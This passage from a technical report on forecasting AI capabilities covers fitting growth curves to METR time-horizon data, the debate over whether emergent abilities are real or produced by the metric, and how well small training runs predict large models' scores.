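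The model that multiplies base and reasoning capabilities is harder to judge. Its fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, and its projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then flattens. METR's 2025 line reaches only about four hours by then, so this projection was also too low. But Ge and colleagues predict a plateau only if no breakthrough as large as reasoning occurs, so if growth continues, a supporter can say that one did. Testing the prediction would require deciding in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

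A theorem about the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points shows how a plateau could follow a long period of fast growth with little warning in the early data. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so before the first inflection point all the components contribute and the product grows exponentially. Each component stops contributing as it saturates, and growth slows in steps until the last one levels off. The theorem doesn't explain why growth sped up after 2023, because its product only ever slows down. The version fitted to METR's data can speed up, because it multiplies the horizon by one plus a sigmoid for reasoning, and this factor stays near one until reasoning starts to matter.

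### Four trajectories, nearly equal scores

A more careful comparison fits every shape to the same data in the same way. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss does this with a Bayesian version of item response theory. A Bayesian analysis starts with prior probabilities for the parameters and updates them with the data. Moss uses individual task results rather than already estimated time horizons, and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. He models each AI model's ability as a curve over time plus a random deviation, so models released on the same day can differ in ability.

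Moss tried four curves for ability. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. The data run to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

| Path of ability | Parameters | One-month horizon: mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
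| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic curves reach the one-month threshold 10 months apart and the 125-year threshold 31 months apart, while the saturating curve almost never reaches either. The dates imply that "one month" means a full calendar month, about 730 hours. If it meant METR's 167 working hours, the linear model would cross that threshold about nine months earlier. The 125-year threshold comes from a published forecast of when AI could automate coding.

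Moss compared the fits using ELPD-LOO, a score that estimates how much probability each curve would assign to each observation if fitted without it. The four totals differ by at most about six points. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, is 0.067 for all four curves. Moss concludes that prior beliefs have to determine the choice of curve, and with it most of the forecast.

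Near-equal prediction scores for competing curves may overstate how hard it is to distinguish them with the data. When analyses test curves by leaving out one observation at a time, an observation is usually one model's result on one task. Leaving out one of GPT-5.2's results still leaves a couple of hundred others for estimating its ability, so the assumed path of ability over time hardly affects the prediction. We would therefore expect near-equal scores even if one of the curves were badly wrong about the next model. Leaving out every result from the newest models would be a stricter test, though it would give only a few predictions to score.

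Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the comparison started too late. METR has data back to GPT-2, and Kwa expected most of the alternatives to fit those years badly, leaving the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law as the best candidates. Moss then refitted all four curves to all the data. Their scores moved even closer together, to within about three points, because the older models add a bend that none of the four smooth curves fits well. Moss also doubts that models from 2019 help much in predicting the next few years.

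Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, was more concerned about the human times, because only about five of the 30 longest tasks have measured times. Moss agrees that treating every human time as exact makes all the intervals in the table too narrow.

Moss and Barry also disagree about 80% horizons. Moss argues that METR's are about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary enormously in difficulty for AI and the hardest ones lower the average success rate. Barry's Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. For forecasting, this disagreement matters less than the choice of curve. With a linear path, switching from a task of typical difficulty to a randomly chosen one delays an 80% horizon of 125 years by 20 months, from December 2032 to August 2034. Switching from a linear to a quadratic path brings it forward by 34 months.

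Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. A hyperbola through two of METR's original scores illustrates why. With o3 at 94 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173, the curve reaches infinity in early August 2026. But METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes. At 411, the curve reaches infinity in January 2026, and at 81 it never does, because the horizon has shrunk since o3. Including more models would make the estimate slightly more stable, but the date would still depend mostly on the last few, which are the hardest to measure.

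### What a selection criterion can decide

Statisticians have formal rules for choosing between curves with different numbers of parameters. For least-squares fits, the two best known are

AIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + 2p and BIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + p·ln(n),

where n is the number of models, SSE is the sum of squared residuals and p is the number of parameters. Lower is better. The first term rewards a close fit and the second charges for each parameter. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, estimates how well a curve would predict a fresh set of scores at the same dates. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, approximates which candidate is most probable given the data, if all of them started out equally likely.

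For the six hypothetical models from earlier, the quadratic exponent cuts the SSE from 1.00 to 0.76, an improvement of 6·ln(1.00/0.76) ≈ 1.65 points. AIC penalizes the extra parameter by 2 points and BIC by 1.79, so the straight line scores better on both, but by less than 0.4 points, which is effectively a tie. A standard correction to AIC for small samples raises the penalty from 2 points to 30, which puts the line ahead by about 28. The improvement in fit is 1.65 points under all three criteria, so the difference in the line's margin comes entirely from the penalty.

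The criteria also depend on the analyst's assumptions about errors, so a large AIC difference can result from a bad error model. When the curves are fitted in minutes, the Wharton sigmoid's AIC is better than an exponential's by more than 10 points, normally a decisive margin. But least squares in minutes assumes that the typical error is the same number of minutes for every model, whether its horizon is two seconds or three hours. Errors proportional to the horizon are far more plausible, and under that assumption the sigmoid's misses on GPT-2 and GPT-4 are large enough to rule it out.

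Cross-validation repeatedly fits a curve to part of the data and tests it on the rest, so it doesn't need a formula for the penalty. It works well when there is plenty of data. METR used it to compare curves for how success falls with task length, leaving out one of about 80 task families at a time. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best, so letting the steepness vary added more noise than information. Even with that much data, several other curves predicted almost as well. Across all the reasonable methods METR tried, estimates of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5.

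A trend over time has few observations to leave out, and the choice of which to leave out matters. Leaving out an AI model from the middle of the record tests interpolation rather than forecasting. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closer to real forecasting by fitting eight curves to the first four or five models, testing them on later ones, then adding one more model and repeating. Its main measure is the error over the following six months. To check whether the best-performing curve came first by luck, it drops one observation at a time and counts another curve as competitive if it does better in at least 5% of these trials.

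Epoch AI compared eight candidate curves on four measures of capability. For three of the four, including METR's time horizons, the results favoured faster growth over a single straight line. Several of the faster curves did well on any one measure, so the results couldn't settle which was best, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, so the comparison couldn't have favoured a plateau whatever the data looked like. A six-month test is also weak evidence about which curve to trust for 2030.

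These methods are still good at eliminating curves, such as one that grows by a constant number of minutes a year or a flexible one that has fitted noise. But they can't distinguish between two curves that agree over the whole tested period, because that requires future scores.

### Averaging over curves

If the data can't determine which curve is right, a forecaster can keep several and weight each one. The weights may come from a model-selection criterion, predictive tests or judgement.

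Each curve's AIC weight is proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is how many AIC points it is behind the best curve. For the six hypothetical models, this gives the straight line 54% and the quadratic exponent 46%. These weights can be used to average the two forecasts, but the result is hard to interpret. Two years out, the quadratic's forecast is 5,000 times the line's, so averaging the horizons themselves gives about 2,300 times the line's forecast. Even if the quadratic's weight were only 1%, the average would be about 50 times the line's forecast. Averaging in doublings instead gives a figure near the middle of the two forecasts, which neither curve predicts.

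Forecasters give more information if they keep the whole mixture and report the probability that the horizon will be above or below a given level. The interval becomes very wide, and the distribution often has two peaks, because the mixture includes the uncertainty about shape that a prediction interval for a single curve leaves out. If a saturating curve has a quarter of the weight and never reaches a one-month horizon, the forecast date for reaching that horizon has no mean, though it still has a median as long as curves that never reach it have less than half the weight.

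Another way to set weights is stacking, which finds the mixture that best predicts left-out observations. Korenblit, a data science student, extended Moss's model to include errors in the human times and added a line that bends once, in early 2024. Stacking gave the bent line 64% of the weight and a straight line the rest. Korenblit calls this "a lean, not a clear win", since the two fit almost equally well. Stacking weights also reflect performance on data from the observed period, so they are little help in judging which curve to trust more five years out.

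AI 2027 predicts accelerating growth. In an example from Moss, someone who shares that view might split the weight evenly between the quadratic and the power law. The mean date for reaching an 80% horizon of 125 years on randomly chosen tasks is then about April 2031. Giving the linear path an equal third of the weight moves the mean to about June 2032. Moss's scores provide no strong reason to leave the linear path out, so the 14-month difference comes from the forecaster's beliefs.

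Astral Codex Ten proposes a rule for forecasters who don't trust anyone's model of AI progress. Under Lindy's law, a process that nobody understands will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the trend began in 2019, it was seven years old when the essay appeared, and the chance that it changes within two years is 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or 22%. The rule quantifies an assumption that people fitting curves usually leave unstated, but the result depends on the start date chosen for the trend. If the trend began with the bend that Korenblit found in early 2024, it was just over two years old, and the same formula gives nearly 50%. Both probabilities cover any change in the curve's shape, including a further speed-up.

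## Whether sudden jumps in ability are real or produced by the metric

All the curves compared so far are smooth, so none of them can forecast an ability that appears suddenly. In 2022, researchers, most of them at Google, collected dozens of apparent examples and called them emergent abilities. A year later, a group at Stanford argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Experiments since then have supported parts of both views.

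### Abilities that only large models had

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a plot of score against scale, models perform at chance level up to some threshold and well above chance after it. Scale is either training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, or the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

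Wei and colleagues' main examples are eight published tests in which models saw a few solved problems in the prompt and then had to solve a new one. Four come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks, and cover arithmetic, unscrambling words, transliterating phonetic symbols and answering questions in Persian. The table gives some of the thresholds that Wei and colleagues list.

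| Task | Model family | Smallest model above chance (parameters) | Its training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 of the subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
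| TruthfulQA, questions chosen to trip up GPT-3 | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Some techniques also worked only on large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks but improved much larger ones. Tests on small models alone would have suggested that neither technique was worth pursuing.

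Scores that stay flat as models grow can still rise at a larger scale. On the Word in Context benchmark, the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. PaLM, which had the same kind of design, also scored at chance with 62 billion parameters but well above it with 540 billion, so a larger model was enough.

But these curves are based on very few models. Training compute rises about tenfold from one PaLM model to the other, and no model in that range shows whether the score jumped at one point or rose throughout. On three of the eight tests (TruthfulQA, Word in Context and a test of mapping concepts onto a grid), only the largest model in one family beat chance. A single high score after several low ones is consistent with a sudden jump, a steep but smooth curve, or a lucky training run.

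BIG-bench's developers used a formula to find breakthroughs. It divides the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the typical change from one model to the next larger one:

emergence score = ± (highest − lowest) / √(median of the squared changes),

with a plus sign if the scores rise. Five models that score 1, 2, 1, 2 and 31% get 30 / 1 = 30. Five models that climb evenly from 1 to 31% get 30 / 7.5 = 4. If the four smaller models all score exactly zero, the median change is zero and the result is infinite. The formula is therefore most sensitive to scores near zero, which a short test measures badly.

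Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring could explain the jumps. They measured the models' loss on the correct answers to six emergent BIG-bench tasks and found that it fell even among small models whose scores were at chance. But they thought the metric was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, which require no long answer, and the falling loss did not show at what scale the score would rise sharply.

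### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about metrics into predictions that they could test. Language models write their answers one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, such as a digit. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N. The chance that it gets one token right is then

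p = exp(−(N/c)^α), with α below zero,

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. If an answer has L tokens, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^L. For a ten-token answer:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
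| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

For a ten-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the expected errors from five to two but adds only 11 percentage points to the share of fully correct answers. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 removes fewer than two more errors but adds 80 points. Someone who saw only the share of fully correct answers would think the ability had appeared late and suddenly.

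Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that forgets to carry a digit may get several later digits wrong too. The more errors cluster in the same answers, the more answers are fully correct at a given per-token accuracy, and the less the metric exaggerates how suddenly ability improves.

Small tests make the illusion stronger. A model with a true success rate of 1% scores zero on 100 questions with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37% of the time. A model at 0.1%, about the level in the table's first row, scores zero about 90% of the time. Both models will score zero in about a third of such tests, even though one has ten times the success rate of the other. Evaluators would need about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing the better model succeed at least once.

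Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this explanation on arithmetic. They had the four GPT-3 models then available, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When every digit had to be right, scores on four- and five-digit answers rose sharply with model size. The same answers improved steadily when the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to add, remove or replace to correct them. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on the strict metric, and accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as the formula predicts.

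This is good evidence that the small models were not at zero, but weaker evidence that progress was smooth. The largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the four points can't reliably distinguish a smooth curve from a jump, whichever they resemble.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports that at most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics produced high emergence scores. In Wei's hand-labelled list of abilities, more than 92% of the jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics: whether the answer exactly matches the target, and whether the model gives the correct option the highest probability. This is weaker evidence that the metrics cause the jumps if most BIG-bench tasks use one of these two, because most jumps would then appear under them whatever the cause.

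A more direct test was to rescore the same answers with a different metric. Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps on several multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, a graded metric.

The researchers also produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly with size. When the researchers counted only the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they were given credit only for getting several in a row right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric caused any particular jump reported in a language model.

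They also object that BIG-bench offers too many chances to find a jump by accident. With about 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, there are about 88,000 combinations (they put the number at about a million). If one in a thousand looked like a jump by luck, there would be 88 false discoveries.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some previously reported jumps appear to be mirages, and that nothing in their paper shows that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) went much further in an article, taking the result as a sign that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable.

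### Jumps under graded scores

The debate often conflates whether an ability changes abruptly, whether anyone could have predicted the change, and whether the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters in practice. In the ten-token example, per-token accuracy improves gradually, and anyone who knew it could have predicted the score. But a user who needs the whole answer to be right would still see an abrupt change from useless models to useful ones.

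Testing whether a jump in ability is abrupt requires a graded score and many closely spaced models. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had both in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. They repeated the tests on the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, about every 43 billion tokens of training. They plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size, and the results for models of different sizes fell on the same curve.

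On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all three models scored at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam benchmarks with graded metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option began to rise at the same loss as before. The Brier score, for which lower is better, did improve earlier, but only up to the level of guessing. With four options, it adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so a model that gives each option 25% scores

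0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model that put 100% on one option every time and was right a quarter of the time would average 1.5. It could halve that score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. Smooth progress on this metric is therefore evidence of growing ability only once the score is better than guessing would give. The LaMDA result needs the same check.

Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve more than a jump. They redefine an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In their formula, the score keeps rising as the loss falls further below a threshold. A bend is nearly as troublesome for a forecaster as a jump, because the flat stretch before it contains no information about where it will come. Their threshold, a loss of 2.2, is also specific to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens, so other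 developers can't assume the same number applies to their models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even when those are hard to know in advance.

Luck in training is another possible cause of jumps. Training runs with identical data and settings still differ in their random seed, which determines the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data. Scaling plots usually show one run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

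At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that mostly failed and those that mostly succeeded. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. Replacing exact match with a graded metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer, did not remove the clusters. So each model really had either learned the method or not, but the chance of learning it changed smoothly with size.

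Suppose a model's chance of success is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% at five successive sizes, so that the average rises by the same amount each time. If a developer trains one model per size, the scaling plot will show a clean switch 57% of the time, with every model failing up to some size and every larger one succeeding. The switch can come at any of the four larger sizes, and it would often come at a different size in a second set of runs.

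Some of the abruptness in these experiments did depend on model size. No single-layer model could handle the longer numbers, and successful runs first appeared suddenly, at three layers in one set of experiments and at two attention heads per layer in another. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that look up information earlier in the text.) But the smallest size at which any run succeeded was well below the size at which most did, so a plot with one run per size would usually put the threshold too high.

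Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters of scores on MMLU. Training large models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values and retrained the whole model with 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, nearly every run scored close to zero. At 10%, some runs still did, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run reached that level. A model three times as large reached it consistently with only 10%. The runs near zero had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format, so at least part of this jump reflects learning the format rather than the subject. Resetting part of a trained model also only approximates training from scratch, and it doesn't show how much luck matters for the largest models.

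*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided the reset by using Pythia, a set of openly available models with many saved training stages. It compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token, a graded metric, stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved stages. Some small models never learned the repetition task. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

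The jumps coincided with changes in the attention heads' patterns. Copying the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the model saved just before the jump restored most of the ability. This is the strongest evidence that some jumps happen in the model itself, though the tasks are tiny and most of the tests use a single prompt. A benchmark score that averages over thousands of skills could still rise smoothly if models learned each skill suddenly but at different times.

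By 2026, researchers had evidence that the metric produces some jumps but not all of them. Lourie and colleagues conclude from the literature that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularities but don't remove them, and on some tasks scores fall, or fall and then rise, as models grow. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump persists when the metric, prompt and subset of questions change, and if there is evidence of a mechanism. Changing the prompt matters because Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attribute purported emergent abilities to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and linguistic knowledge.

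### Predicting a jump in advance

If small models succeed very rarely rather than never, a forecaster can measure their success rates by giving them more attempts at each question. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models answer each question repeatedly, up to about 100,000 times, until one or two answers were right. The number of right answers divided by the number of attempts estimates the success rate, even when that rate is as low as one in 100,000.

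If loss falls as a power law and the whole answer must be right, the success rate P should follow

P = exp(−c·N^(−α)), so that log(−log P) = log c − α·log N,

where N is again the number of parameters, and c and α are positive. A plot of log(−log P) against log N is then a straight line, which analysts can extend to larger models. Hu and colleagues fitted such curves to individual questions, using models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. They trained two series of models on different data.

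| Task | Predicted score | Actual score | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs), first series | 5.99% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis), second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05% is the best of the four, but the others are also good. Emoji Movie was a standard example of an emergent ability, and an ordinary test would have shown almost nothing at these success rates. But the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model in the fit. The method also doesn't yet work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements, so it can't resolve the disagreement over MMLU.

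The straight-line rule failed on five of eight tests of learning unusual patterns from examples, where success rates grew faster than the rule allows. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to tell whether the rule held. Hu and colleagues could fit curves to the faster growth afterwards but did not claim to predict it.

Hu and colleagues also tried to explain the speed-up. If a task has several steps and success on each follows the formula, performance on the whole task should improve more and more slowly, because the hardest step eventually limits it. Performance should speed up when a model can solve the task in several ways, because success comes to depend mostly on the fastest-improving method. The second explanation fits the curves, though they call their test of it superficial. If it is right, a curve fitted to early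 successes may describe a method that larger models no longer rely on.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tackled the harder case in which every available model is at chance. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples make it appear earlier. They describe a model's score as

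score = A·max(E − loss, 0) + B,

which is flat at B until the loss falls to E and then rises at a rate set by A. They fine-tuned models on different amounts of data, D, and fitted the position of the bend with

E(D) = k·(log D)^a + C.

To predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They fitted this formula to saved training stages of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted bend was within 0.1 of the true one, measured in loss. They then left out the later training stages to test how early the method could predict the bend. On MMLU, it worked with models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The gap was 3.9 times on the school maths problems and only about twice on the other two benchmarks. If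 compute doubled every six months, these gaps would give roughly six months' to a year's notice.

Those results are backtests on four tasks, and the researchers compared versions of the formula on the same four. They made one real forecast, using Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a hard programming benchmark. Even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not test this because they did not have a larger model trained on the same data.

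Signals inside a model might warn of a jump when scores don't, but the evidence is mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a capability can appear suddenly while the mechanisms behind it develop gradually, but that internal and visible changes need not come at the same time. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their seeds and tracked when each learned to copy repeated sequences. One attention pattern reliably formed before the skill appeared, by a median of 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run. Howe used half the models to set a 300-step forecast window, and all 15 of the others learned the skill within it. Under the same rule, the forecast was also correct for all 10 new models with a different configuration and for 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language.

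The rule then failed on a language designed to trick it, in which the early pattern was useful for something else. It gave false alarms in all ten runs where Howe had made copying impossible to learn. Adding a second signal fixed this, but doing so required knowing how the ability works. The forecasts also cover only when a particular model will learn something during training, not how large a model has to be to learn it at all.

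### When only a complete answer counts

Graded metrics are easier to forecast, but they may not measure what people care about. Snell and colleagues argue that in many practical and policy settings, the result that matters is all-or-nothing. A program with 99 correct lines and one fatal error still doesn't run. Hu and colleagues similarly object that changing the metric does not explain the sudden rise in the score that evaluators wanted to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on human preferences, and knew of no study of whether people's judgements have all-or-nothing thresholds.

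A forecaster can still predict the graded score and convert it into the all-or-nothing one, but the conversion magnifies errors. Suppose the forecast for per-token accuracy is 0.90, give or take 0.03. The chance of getting a ten-token answer completely right is then between 25% and 48%. For a 100-token answer, it is between about one in a million and one in 1,400, a factor of nearly 800. The conversion also assumes that mistakes are independent, and any error from that assumption grows with the length of the answer.

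METR's time horizons avoid this conversion by keeping pass-or-fail scoring but varying task length, so even GPT-3, which failed nearly all the longer tasks, has a measurable horizon. This works if short tasks test the abilities that long ones require. If month-long projects also require an ability that no shorter task tests, such as noticing that weeks of earlier work rested on a mistake, even a perfectly smooth trend in time horizons could not be used to predict when models will acquire it.

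## Whether small training runs predict the scores of large ones

A company can train a series of small models on the same data, at sizes it chooses, and extrapolate to the large model it plans to build, instead of fitting a curve to models that already exist. The main obstacle is the computation required. Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text, and developers usually increase both together. A model ten times as large then takes about a hundred times as much computation to train, so almost every point in the fit comes from a small model.

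Researchers have used small training runs to predict the training loss of far larger ones. Their predictions have been much less consistent for scores on downstream tasks, which test what a trained model can do.

### Predictions made before training ended

The best-known success is GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted

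L(C) = a·C^b + c

to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. C is compute, b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate.

OpenAI also registered predictions for the HumanEval programming test. It fitted

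−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where α and k are positive. A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve it. Very low pass rates are hard to measure, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published graph shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. OpenAI states that the other groups came out almost as well, except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

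This was a real forecast, but of an unusual quantity, the average logarithm of the pass rate. If a model solves one problem on 90% of attempts and another on 1%, its average pass rate is 45.5%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 9.5%. The prediction therefore can't be treated as a forecast of the 67% that GPT-4 scored on the whole test.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the benchmark accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta first used small models to relate compute to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, then fitted a sigmoid relating that loss to accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low, although the largest of the small models had used about 1/3,800 of the final model's compute. Meta also fitted the sigmoid to its older Llama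 2 models, which had used more compute than the small ones, so only the loss had to be extrapolated from the small runs alone.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the two-step method on more tasks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of training data for each. They fitted

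L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

to predict the loss on the correct answers, and

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

to convert the loss into a score, with a negative so that accuracy rises as loss falls. The targets were two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The whole ladder cost less than 1% of the compute used to train both.

| Forecast | Target's compute, as a multiple of the largest small run's | Result |
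|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss on code | At least 10,000 | Highly accurate |
| GPT-4, most of HumanEval | At least 1,000 | Accurate on five groups of problems out of six |
| Llama 3 405B, ARC Challenge | 3,800 | Slightly too low |
| 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, eight tasks | About 80 and 200 | Average miss of 4 percentage points |

Bhagia and colleagues predicted scores to within two points on four of their eight tasks, including MMLU, the exam benchmark on which small models often score at chance. But they used a format in which the model's answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. In the usual format, where the model picks a letter, the ladder models were too weak for their scores to be informative. To forecast scores in that format, the researchers had to use data from the target models' own training, up to about halfway through for the smaller one.

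### How an error in the loss reaches the score

Chaining two fitted curves passes the error of one into the other. For a small error in the predicted loss,

error in accuracy ≈ slope of the sigmoid × error in loss,

and the slope is greatest at the sigmoid's midpoint, where its size is |a|·k/4. With the values that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, this comes to 0.9 for MMLU and 2.3 for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. An error of 0.01 in the loss can therefore shift the forecast by up to 0.9 percentage points on MMLU and 2.3 on HellaSwag. The table shows the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, each as a percentage of the true value.

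| Task | Error in predicted loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error in accuracy, given the predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| Winogrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, the final forecast was 10.4 points too low. The sigmoid would have been nearly five points too low even with the true loss, and the overestimated loss added the other five or six. On Winogrande and BoolQ, the two curves' errors partly cancelled, so the final forecast was more accurate than the sigmoid's forecast from the true loss. An accurate final forecast doesn't prove that both curves were right, and they could miss badly on a model of another size. Bhagia and colleagues left Winogrande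 and BoolQ out of their main eight tasks because the measurements were noisy.

They also found a warning sign that forecasters can check in advance, which is how much the largest ladder model's loss on a task fluctuates between saved stages near the end of training. Tasks with more fluctuation tended to have larger sigmoid errors on the target model, with a correlation of 0.82 across ten tasks. Extrapolating further also increased the error on MMLU, which rose from 1.3% to about 12% when the researchers cut the ladder's compute from 3.2% of the target's to 0.1%.

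One way to avoid compounding errors is to skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy Q directly to compute with

−log Q = A/C^α,

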